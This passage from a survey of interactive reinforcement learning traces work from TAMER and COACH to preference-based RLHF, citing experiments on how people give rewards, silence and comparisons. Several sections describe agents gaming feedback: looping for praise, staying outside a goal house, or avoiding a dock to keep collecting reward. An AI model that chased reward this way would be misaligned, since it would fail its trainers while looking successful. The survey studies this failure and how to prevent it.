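| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People in the three groups tended to reward the step when it improved on the agent's earlier behaviour and punish it when it didn't. A fixed reward function would have given the step the same score in all three groups, so this is a problem for any program that treats feedback as samples of such a function. Suppose a trainer's dog gradually improves from bad to good. She praises the detour at first and punishes it later, so a program that averages her ratings will score it near zero. The average loses the information in her feedback that the detour is better than crossing the green but worse than the shortest route.

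MacGlashan and his co-authors argue that the advantage is a good model of this kind of feedback, and they built the COACH algorithm on that idea. If a trainer values the shortest route at 10, the detour at 8 and crossing the green at 0, the detour is 8 points better than a bad dog's usual route and 2 points worse than a good dog's. This fits the praise for bad dogs and the punishment for good ones. It doesn't explain why alright dogs received the lowest ratings of all, since the detour was their usual route and its advantage was therefore zero.

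Only the bad group differed reliably from the others, so the gap between the alright and good groups may be due to chance. Participants may also have become annoyed when the dog took the same detour for the third time, regardless of how they had used the slider. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but the advantage is only a rough model of that dependence.

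### Rewards as messages

One explanation for these ratings is that people use rewards to communicate with the learner, not as incentives. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. If rewards are incentives, a teacher has to make sure that the learner can't collect more reward by going round in circles. If they are messages, praise for a step means "this is correct", and a loop of praised steps does no harm, because a learner that uses praise only to identify correct actions has no reason to repeat the loop.

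Their task used a three-by-three grid. A virtual dog had to walk from the bottom left corner up the side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and stay out of the garden that filled the other four squares. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated one step by each of 24 dogs, on a scale from a shock (−1) to treats (+1).

Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would have rewarded a dog for walking in a loop. One loop, up the path and back to the start through the garden, earned an average of 1.20, more than the highest possible reward for a single step. The participants seemed to understand that a dog would like this. For example, 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback. In an earlier paper on the same data, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues found only one participant whose feedback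 followed the pattern that suits a reward-maximising learner.

People meant different things by their signals. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the experimenters had expected. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of this second group knew where the dog was supposed to go, since 11 of them had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. A program that takes every reward to mean "that was the correct action" would therefore misinterpret many of these teachers' signals.

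Ho and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on the kind of reward. One group of 40 people could respond only physically, with options from shocks to biscuits, and another group of 40 could only scold or praise. In the first group 36 people gave feedback that rewarded a loop, and in the second group 35 did.

Three further experiments, with 180 participants each, used virtual pupils that actually learned. Some pupils ran programs designed to maximise reward, while others used the feedback to infer which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently learned to go into the house. The reward-maximisers tended to stay outside, where they could collect more praise. Participants did not reduce the rewards that these pupils were exploiting. Programs that were better at maximising reward tended to be harder to teach.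 The results were similar when the pupil was a virtual four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

These experiments don't fully separate two explanations: people may mean their rewards as messages, or they may simply have failed to see what was going wrong. To get rid of a loop, a teacher has to notice it and then adjust her rewards for several steps at once, which is hard to do within ten short training rounds. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) gives some support to the first explanation. It found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. Under either explanation, ordinary feedback isn't safe for a learning algorithm to maximise.

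### What silence means

A teacher can also convey something by not responding. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, show that people train agents in many different ways. Some trainers praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, so their silence suggests that the agent did something wrong. Silence from trainers who punish mistakes and ignore correct actions suggests the opposite.

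What a trainer's silence means depends on how often she praises correct actions and punishes wrong ones, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the difference. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions, punishes 20% of wrong ones and otherwise does nothing. If the agent's action was equally likely to be right or wrong before she responded, her silence means that it was right with a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. For a trainer who praises 20% of correct actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones, the probability is 80%. If a trainer responds to correct and wrong actions at the same rate, the probability stays at 50% when she is silent.

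A program therefore has to be told the trainer's habits or infer them during training. The conference version of this work, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, introduced algorithms that take these habits into account. In tests with users, these algorithms learned the right response to each of several situations faster than algorithms that treated the feedback as numbers.

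People often give no feedback, even when they have little else to do. Cederborg and colleagues showed 26 volunteers videos of the game Pac-Man in which the character paused after each move so that the volunteers could press one key for "correct" or another for "bad". On average, the volunteers pressed neither key for 30% of moves.

The experimenters then tried to control what people meant by silence. They told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval and the other half that it would treat silence as disapproval. Both groups watched mirror images of videos they had already rated, so they were judging the same moves again without realising it. The experimenters measured the quality of the feedback by training agents on it and averaging the agents' scores over 1,000 games.

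| Feedback used | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |

Telling people that silence means "good" removed most of the benefit of having a teacher on the second board. This is probably because the instruction also asked them to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, so they may have criticised many reasonable moves. Tiredness from rating moves for some time is a poor explanation, because scores hardly fell for the group given the opposite instruction.

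People may react visibly to a robot even when they press no buttons. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies how robots can learn from such reactions, describes an online experiment from the Covid pandemic. She recorded people's faces while they played a game with a robot, then used their expressions, gaze and head position to try to predict which of its behaviours they preferred. She says this worked "decently well". Although this was only one game, it suggests that a program which records only button presses misses some information about what people prefer.

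### Late and fading feedback

People also take time to react. MacGlashan and colleagues, citing a 2012 thesis by W. Bradley Knox, put the usual delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. This hardly matters in a game that waits for the player, but their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time its trainer responded. If the robot had been turning and had just begun to drive forward, a program that applied the feedback to the latest action would reward driving forward when the trainer meant to reward turning. Designers can assign the feedback to an earlier action or spread it over several, but either way they have to guess how long the trainer took to react.

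The amount of feedback also changes over time. Cobot's users gave less of it as the months went by. When Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a virtual dog that was programmed to improve, the rewards for correct steps shrank steadily but never disappeared. After the dog had completed the task perfectly for seven days of game time, an ordinary correct step still earned about 0.4 out of a maximum of 1.

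As with Cobot, trainers may respond less because they are satisfied or because they are tired. Fatigue can't explain why the same step received opposite ratings in the virtual-dog experiment, since all three groups had watched two walks before they rated it. Fatigue could still explain part of the decline in longer sessions.

A trainer may stop responding because she is satisfied, or because she is tired or bored. To find out which, a designer could make a well-trained agent commit an obvious mistake. A satisfied trainer should start responding again, while a tired or bored one might not. The reason for her silence matters because a program that records missing praise as a reward of 0 will lower its estimate of an action that a satisfied trainer has come to expect.

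Trainers sometimes give more feedback as a session goes on. In Sophie's Kitchen, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and Breazeal had expected it to fall. Many participants said in interviews that they gave more rewards once they concluded that their feedback was helping. A trainer's effort therefore seems to depend partly on whether she can see the agent responding.

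### Commands compared with rewards

People try to give instructions even through a reward button, so it seems natural to let them instruct the agent directly. Senft and colleagues rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen and had 40 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, teach the robot with two systems. One used rewards and guidance, much like Thomaz and Breazeal's. In the other, called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), the robot looked at whatever it was about to use and waited two seconds. The teacher could let it continue or click on something else, which the robot would then use instead.

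SPARC needs no reward button because the program automatically gives a reward of 0.5 to any action the teacher selects and 0.25 to any she allows. A click therefore decides what the robot does now and makes it more likely to do the same in future.

Each of the 40 participants had three sessions with each system, and half the participants started with SPARC. Only 12.5% of participants taught the whole task with rewards and guidance, whereas participants using SPARC succeeded in 79 of 120 sessions. In the first session, the median teaching time was 9 minutes with SPARC and 16 minutes with rewards. Participants also rated SPARC as less work, and the robot made fewer task-ending mistakes while being trained with it. Thirty-eight participants preferred SPARC, and half of all participants explained their preference in terms of control. Ten found the reward system more natural, one of them because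 "people learn from their mistakes faster".

Few people succeeded with rewards, although 12 of 13 had done so in the earlier study. Senft and colleagues think that their participants didn't reward correct actions consistently enough, and that the earlier participants had known more about machine learning. Their program may also have contributed. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, it did not pass credit back to earlier steps, so a reward for the finished cake did not reinforce the steps that led to it. Both systems had this limitation, but it mattered less in SPARC, where every step earned a reward automatically.

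The two systems also differed in other ways. SPARC let people direct any action, while the guidance clicks didn't cover movements between the shelf, the table and the oven. SPARC's robot also showed what it was about to do, whereas the other robot showed only what it was unsure about. The study is strong evidence that beginners do better with SPARC than with this particular reward system, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from control alone.

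Silence is a problem for SPARC too. It treats two seconds without a click as approval, so if the teacher looks away, the program rewards whatever the robot does next. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher has to pay attention the whole time and may later have to correct mistakes the robot learned this way. Still, many participants made good use of doing nothing. More than a third checked that the robot was ready for its test by letting it complete the whole task without a command.

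### What simulated teachers leave out

Studies like these take time and money, so many researchers test their algorithms on simulated teachers, programs that give feedback according to a rule. Griffith and colleagues used only a simulated teacher in 2013 to test their method of combining human feedback with a learned policy. Experimenters can use simulated teachers thousands of times under identical conditions. But the simplest ones follow a fixed rule and respond immediately, whatever the agent did before.

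Ho and colleagues compared simulated and human teachers on the same task. One simulated teacher gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, punished steps into the garden or backwards, and gave nothing for ordinary progress. It taught every learning program, including the reward-maximisers that real people had failed to teach. A researcher who tested only with this teacher would have concluded that all the programs were suitable for human feedback. Another simulated teacher, which praised each correct step as many people do, worked mainly with the programs that treated feedback as a message.

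Simulated teachers can also be worse than people. The one in the Pac-Man experiment knew a strategy that always won, and it criticised any move that differed from it. On both boards, its feedback was less useful than that of volunteers who had received no instruction about silence. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the opposite. They found that the simulated teacher had criticised moves that belonged to other winning strategies, whereas a person might approve of several good ways to play. This result is partly due to the rule they chose, and a simulated teacher that recognised every winning move might have done better than the volunteers.

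Tests with real people can be unrealistic too. The Pac-Man volunteers rated recordings that stopped after every move, so they didn't need to react quickly and never saw an agent respond to their feedback.

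## Learning directly from praise and criticism

From about 2008, researchers built agents that learned only from a trainer's live praise and criticism. These agents had no task reward, so their objective was whatever the trainer approved of. They are now mainly of historical interest, as early relatives of the methods used to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER, the best known of them, among the first methods that resembled modern RLHF.

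Their designers had to decide what a press of the "plus" button measures. Suppose the robot in the corridor steps right from cell 3 and the program records a +1.

The program can treat the +1 as a reward to sum over time, as the programs behind Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen did. This interpretation leads to loops when a trainer praises every correct step.

The trainer can also use the +1 to rate the action's long-run value. She has already foreseen that going right leads to the dock, so the program doesn't need to add up future rewards and picks the action with the highest score. This works as long as she scores actions on roughly the same scale.

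The +1 can instead mean that the action was better than what the robot usually does in that cell, which makes the +1 an estimate of the advantage. If the robot always goes right, going right again is no better than usual, so the trainer can stop praising it without implying that anything is wrong. The virtual-dog experiment only roughly supports this interpretation. COACH treats feedback as advantage, while TAMER treats it as long-run worth.

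### TAMER: predicting the trainer's judgement

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). An ordinary reinforcement learner has to work out which of its many past actions led to a delayed reward. An attentive trainer can do much of this work for the agent. If she sees a Tetris piece land where it will cause trouble later, she can press "minus" straight away. Her signal then labels a recent action, and predicting that label is a standard supervised learning problem.

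The program keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), of the feedback it expects for action a in state s. At each time step it does the following:

1. It checks whether the trainer has given any feedback since the last step. If she hasn't, it leaves the model alone, because she may have looked away or be satisfied.
2. If she has, it subtracts the predicted feedback from the actual feedback and adjusts the model to remove part of the error.
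3. It takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

When the agent acts several times a second, the program also has to estimate which action the trainer was responding to. TAMER uses a probability distribution over her reaction time and gives each recent step a share of the credit equal to the probability that she was responding to it. Suppose steps last 0.15 seconds and her delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The latest step gets no credit, since she can't have reacted to it yet. The one before gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. Suppose also that every prediction starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the three steps are unrelated. A +1 then raises their predictions by 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875.

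An agent that always takes the action with the highest Ĥ never explores at random, but Knox and Stone found that this was enough for their tasks. If that action is bad, the trainer punishes it until its Ĥ falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

TAMER chooses each action using only the feedback it predicts for that action. Poole and Lee (2021) show in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that this amounts to setting the discount factor for human feedback to 0. Including feedback predicted for later actions would count the future twice, because the trainer has already taken it into account. The model only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, even if it doesn't predict her scores accurately.

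Poole and Lee describe later work by Knox and Stone in which agents added up predicted feedback over time. These agents coped better than short-sighted ones when the experimenters changed the layout of a grid, because they could work out a new route to a place they had learned to value. But people tend to praise more than they punish, and the agents began to collect praise instead of finishing the task. Knox and Stone solved this by treating the task as one that continues after the agent reaches the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off future reward.

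### Tetris, Mountain Car and bowling

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two games. The trainers had two keys, one for positive and one for negative feedback, and knew nothing about how the agent learned. At least a quarter of the trainers for each game couldn't program.

Nine people trained Tetris agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game of the recorded run. Knox and Stone compared this average with published results for programs that learned alone.

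| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy policy search | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other methods, but two of them eventually played thousands of times better. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The comparison also leaves out the trainers' practice and what they already knew about Tetris. It shows how much a person can teach in a few games but is weak evidence of which program learns better.

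In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. Nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents for 20 attempts, and Knox and Stone counted only the last two agents from each person. They compared these with two versions of Sarsa that learned from the task reward, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the 3-attempt version throughout. They also did better than the 20-attempt version for about the first five attempts, and were comparable to it after that. The best five trainers' agents beat both versions, while the worst five trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

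TAMER's original model was linear. It added up weighted features of the state and action, which is too simple for raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested the new version on the Atari game Bowling. The agent saw two consecutive frames at a time, or 51,200 pixel values. No trainer could supply enough feedback to teach a network to interpret these from scratch, so the experimenters first used images from random play to train part of the network to compress each pair of frames into 100 numbers and reconstruct it. The trainer's feedback then only had to train a small network that took these numbers as input, and the program stored every signal to learn from it repeatedly.

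Nine trainers each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. They gave on the order of 1,000 feedback signals per session. After about 7 minutes the agents' average score passed the trainers', and by the end it had passed a professional game tester's. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. Nine people using the original TAMER for the same time failed to produce a useful agent, as did Double DQN and A3C, two standard deep reinforcement learning methods that learned from the game's score. Warnell and colleagues note that such methods had reached only 35 to 70 points in Bowling even after days of training.

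This is good evidence that people can teach an agent to outperform them at a task, which is hard to do with demonstrations. But Bowling, the only game the experimenters tested, was a favourable choice because its score arrives long after the throw that earned it, while a person can see at once whether a throw was good.

The result also depended on the assumed delay. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that mattered. Agents learned better when the program spread credit evenly over about four seconds than when it concentrated credit on the most recent second, as Knox and Stone had suggested. A designer therefore has to know what trainers in a particular task wait to see before they give feedback.

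### COACH: adjusting the policy directly

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, has no model of the trainer. It has a policy π with adjustable parameters θ. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, the program updates them by

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the probability of action a in state s. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for likely actions being updated more often because the agent takes them more often.

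In a standard actor-critic method, the critic calculates r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is how much better or worse a step went than expected. On average this equals the action's advantage, so MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the critic's calculation with the trainer's feedback, and the program no longer needs a value function.

Praise of this kind fades as the agent improves. Suppose that stopping in front of a ball is worth 10 and driving past it slowly is worth 8. If the agent does each half the time, its average is 9, so the advantage is 1 for stopping and −1 for driving past. Once it stops 90% of the time, its average is 9.8, so the advantage is only 0.2 for stopping and −1.8 for driving past. A trainer who gradually praises the same good action less is therefore giving the kind of feedback COACH is designed for.

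The trainer can't see the policy's probabilities, so she has to judge the agent's usual behaviour by watching it. In the basic update, being too strict or too lenient by the same amount for every action in a state does no harm on average. The probabilities always sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and a constant added to all the feedback cancels out.

Bahrpeyma classifies TAMER as reward replacement and COACH as guidance that acts on the policy's gradient. COACH's trainer sets the whole objective, although "guidance" could suggest that she is only helping.

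### The same feedback in both algorithms

Suppose a robot is always in the same state, in front of a ball, and can either drive past slowly or stop. It used to ram the ball, so the trainer gives +3 when it first drives past slowly. She gives +5 when it first stops. After that she expects it to stop and gives only +1 each time it does.

Both programs use a learning rate of 0.5. TAMER keeps a separate prediction for each action, starting at 0. COACH has a single parameter z, the preference for stopping, which makes the probability of stopping 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both actions start with a probability of 50%. The robot tries each action once before it chooses for itself.

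| Action and feedback | TAMER: Ĥ(slow) | TAMER: Ĥ(stop) | COACH: probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Slow, +3 | 1.5 | 0 | 32% |
| Stop, +5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Stop, +1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 75% |
| Stop, +1 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 77% |

After the last signal, TAMER chooses to drive past slowly, although the trainer has just praised the robot for stopping. TAMER had predicted more than +1 for stopping, so the +1 lowered its prediction. In COACH, any praise for stopping makes stopping more likely.

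In TAMER, the trainer can fix the problem with a single −1 for driving past, which lowers that prediction to 0.25. But she has to be watching when the robot drives past, and she may be puzzled about why it forgot.

A different trainer might score on a fixed scale, always giving +3 for driving past and +5 for stopping. This works well for TAMER, whose predictions settle at 3 and 5. COACH also moves towards stopping on average, at a rate that depends only on the difference of 2 between the scores. But each time it drives past, it becomes more likely to do so again, because that earns praise too. A few unlucky choices early on can therefore slow its learning.

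### Teaching a robot by remote control

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of them trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that could send +1, −1 or +4. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each signal to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier.

It also used eligibility traces, which let one signal affect many earlier actions. A trace is a running total of the policy adjustments for recent steps:

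e ← λe + ∇π / π

The program then changes the parameters by α f e. The decay rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the credit given to older steps fades. For +1 and −1 it was 0.95, so a step's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4 it was 0.9999, so halving took nearly four minutes. The +4 button therefore rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session so far.

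The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

- following a pink ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

To teach the last of these, the trainer used the ball as a lure, as one might with an animal. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used it to lead the robot to the cylinder and pressed +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

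With TAMER, the robot learned the three behaviours that involved only the ball but neither of the other two. It tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones, so the trainer had to repeat them. MacGlashan and colleagues isolated the cause in a separate test, where the robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving it a rapid burst of rewards, which the program added together, and then taught it to move towards the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but when they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. As in the worked example, one small reward had lowered the prediction for staying below the prediction for moving.

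These results show that the problem is real, but they are weak evidence about which algorithm would suit most people. The only trainer was a co-author who knew how COACH worked and deliberately used the training strategies it was designed for.

### When COACH learns the wrong thing

Because it uses traces, COACH also credits each action with later feedback, much as a reward learner does. This is harmless when the feedback is the true advantage, because the advantages of later steps average out to zero. Other kinds of feedback don't average out this way.

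In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can settle on a poor policy if trainers give the immediate reward for each step, or give 1 for every correct action and 0 for every other. This happens because COACH ignores the task's discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. If γ is 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so right is better. With a trace that doesn't fade, COACH values left at 14 and right at 10, so it learns to go left. A fading trace does discount later feedback, but COACH still gives decisions late in an attempt as much weight as early ones, whereas the discounted objective gives them less.

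Their variant, episodic COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ, uses a trace that doesn't fade and clears it at the start of each attempt. They proved that it converges with immediate rewards, with correct-or-not feedback and with advantages. For immediate rewards, this means reaching a local optimum or a saddle point, which isn't always the best policy. They write in the abstract that the original COACH can be suboptimal with all three, but conclude later that it should converge with advantages, as MacGlashan and colleagues had argued.

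The proof for correct-or-not feedback also assumes that a correct agent keeps earning 1 at every step forever. If the attempt and the feedback both end at the goal, the conclusion can fail. In the corridor with γ at 0.9, a robot in cell 4 earns 1 by stepping right into the dock. If it instead keeps stepping left and then right, it earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74. An agent that sums this feedback should therefore avoid the dock, even though the trainer never praised a wrong step.

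Shah and colleagues compared the algorithms on a 10 × 10 grid with three kinds of simulated feedback: immediate rewards, advantages, and whether each action was correct. Episodic COACH and Q-learning did well with all three. TAMER did well with feedback on whether each action was correct, which is the kind it was designed for. It had some difficulty with advantages and did badly with immediate rewards, which don't reflect an action's later consequences. The proofs assume a consistent trainer. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people don't usually give immediate rewards, so that part of the proof matters least in practice.

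### Larger networks, familiar problems

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, gave COACH a neural network, much as Warnell and colleagues had done for TAMER. Their Deep COACH also stores stretches of past behaviour and learns from them again. It keeps the action probabilities close together so that a few signals can change which action is most likely, because a trainer who sees no response may give up.

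In a slowed-down version of Minecraft, Deep COACH learned from images to walk to a gold block in a room and, in a second task, to patrol the room's edge clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it patrolled with frequent stops and in some trials forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH had lapses too, but usually corrected them. The original COACH, which used a linear policy, couldn't reliably do either task.

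The only trainers were two of the paper's authors, with just five trials of the first task and three of the second. Arumugam and colleagues say they wanted to show what was possible, not that most users would succeed. The results from the nine Bowling trainers are better evidence of how other users would do, though they cover only one game.

### Recent work on live feedback

Researchers still study these methods on a small scale. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how a robot's appearance relates to people's tendency to give too much positive feedback when they train it with TAMER. *CueLearner* (2025) asks trainers how an action should change instead of how good it was. Trainers only have to give a simple multiple-choice answer, but it gives the agent more information than a score.

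The largest body of data comes from GUIDE, a 2024 system for which 50 people scored agents continuously on a scale from −1 to 1. Each person spent 5 minutes on a bowling game, 10 on a treasure hunt and 10 on hide and seek. GUIDE went back to treating feedback as reward, adding people's scores to a task reward that arrived only at the end, so people weren't the only source of the objective. It also trained a model to predict their scores, and this model supplied the scores once they had left.

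Ji and Chen (2025) argue in *Pref-GUIDE* that this model learns from inconsistent data, because people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to reach the goal. They plotted one person's scores and found that similar behaviour had received very different scores, especially in the two longer games. The plot doesn't show whether the person's standard changed or they scored carelessly, but either would mislead a model that predicts raw scores.

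To solve this, they compare only scores given close together. They take ten consecutive scores, covering 5 seconds, and form all 45 possible pairs, recording which behaviour the person rated higher in each. They count a pair as a tie if its scores differ by less than 5% of the scale. If someone has become stricter over ten minutes, both scores in a pair shift about equally, so the higher one stays higher. The method therefore avoids much of the problem that made TAMER unlearn, without assuming that scores are advantages.

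A reward model trained on these pairs did better than GUIDE's when the original feedback was good. Ji and Chen also combined all the evaluators' models by voting, which made up for careless individuals. In the harder games, agents trained on the combined judgement did better than agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts.

### The cost of watching

Ji and Chen wanted a better reward model because people can't supervise an agent indefinitely. After the trainer leaves, a TAMER agent can keep using its model of her and a COACH agent keeps its policy, but neither learns anything new. In Bowling, trainers gave a signal roughly once a second for 15 minutes, which is manageable. But deep reinforcement learning often needs tens of millions of frames, and at Bowling's 20 frames a second, watching even 10 million would take about 139 hours.

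Poole and Lee review a way to make supervision less tiring by reading feedback from the trainer's brain. When someone sees a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can detect a characteristic response that begins within about 0.3 seconds, and a program can treat it as negative feedback. The trainer doesn't have to press anything, but she still has to pay attention to the agent, and the signal is noisy.

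## Learning an objective from comparisons: the route to RLHF

Picking the better of two recordings is easier than scoring an agent live. The person can do it when she has time, while the agent keeps practising, and she doesn't have to keep her scores consistent over time. She needn't be good at the task either. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) adds that people struggle to control some simulated robots, which have many joints and bodies unlike ours, or to tell whether a single action was good, but they can see which of two movements looks better.

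### Rankings in place of numbers

In 2011, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from judgements such as "this is better than that" instead of numerical rewards.

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarms of small robots without a simulator. An expert can hardly demonstrate the task, because a robot's sensors and motors differ from her own body. She often knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do. The paper's method therefore learns from her rankings. The robot carries out a policy, and she ranks it against earlier ones. The program uses her rankings to estimate how good any policy is. The robot then tries out new policies by itself, and the program picks one for her to rank next.

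The expert could be expected to give only between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings, so the program added a bonus to a policy's estimated quality if the policy visited different states from those she had already seen. Randomly generated policies are usually so uninteresting that nobody can rank them, so Akrour and colleagues chose the first two policies for the variety of their behaviour. They tested the method on a robot looking for a target in a maze and on a pair of robots that had to synchronise their movements.

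The other group, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, objected in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) that many numerical rewards are arbitrary. A longer version, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, gives the example of a medical study that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. It also cites chess books, which mark a good move with "!" and a blunder with "??", so a reader learns which move is better but not how many more games it would win.

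Their program learns to rank the actions available in each state, whereas Akrour's ranks whole policies. Unlike a policy that outputs only one action, a ranking also gives the agent a second-best action to explore. Their framework allows two outcomes to be incomparable, for example when one treatment works better but the other has milder side effects. However, they tested the program with preferences derived from the measured results of simulated attempts, so the tests show little about how well people can supply preferences.

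### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, continued this work with a method that chose which questions to ask. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, followed the same basic approach but used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. They also asked people to compare clips lasting one or two seconds instead of whole attempts. This let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, with less than ten times as much human time.

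Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. She picks one, calls it a tie or says that she can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the choices so far.

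The person therefore sees new kinds of behaviour as the policy changes. The program requests comparisons more often at the beginning, when the reward model has been trained on only a few, than it does later.

To fit the reward model, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and his co-authors used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R(A) is the total reward that the reward model predicts for clip A, then

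P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[R(A) − R(B)])

Suppose the predicted rewards for the three steps in clip A are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and those for clip B are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2 and 1, a gap of 1, so the model predicts that the person will choose A with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her choice. This loss is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Training on either choice changes the gap, but B's effect is about 2.7 times as strong because the model gave it a lower probability.

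The model estimates how much better one clip is than another from how consistently people prefer it, because a single choice doesn't show this. If people prefer clip A to clip B 73% of the time, the best-fitting difference in reward is 1, and at 95% it is about 2.9. This can distort the rewards when a difference is obvious but trivial. If nearly everyone notices a spelling mistake but only half notice a false claim, the spelling mistake can get the larger penalty.

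People also occasionally click the wrong button, even when the difference is clear. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, so a single mistake has less influence.

The choices also don't determine the overall level of the reward, since adding 1 to the predicted reward of every step changes none of the predictions if the clips are equally long. In a task that ends at the goal, such a constant could make an agent put off finishing, as praise for every step did in the example of places A and B. Christiano's agents received no signal that an attempt had ended, so a constant gave them no reason to delay. The researchers had removed that signal because it could reveal the goal, not to prevent delay. For example, an agent whose attempts stop whenever it falls over could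 learn to stay upright without any human feedback.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Most pairs of clips would improve the reward model very little. To find useful pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the choices. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. Suppose the models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning one comparison, and 52%, 50% and 48% in another. The average is 50% both times, but the second pair is probably a tie, so the program shows a person the first.

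This crude method sometimes made performance worse than choosing pairs at random. The models can disagree about a pair because it shows strange behavior that a good policy would never produce, and an answer about it may be of little use. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same difficulty for language models. A program has to find the uncertainty that matters for improving the policy, which may not be the largest.

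### What a few hours of comparisons could teach

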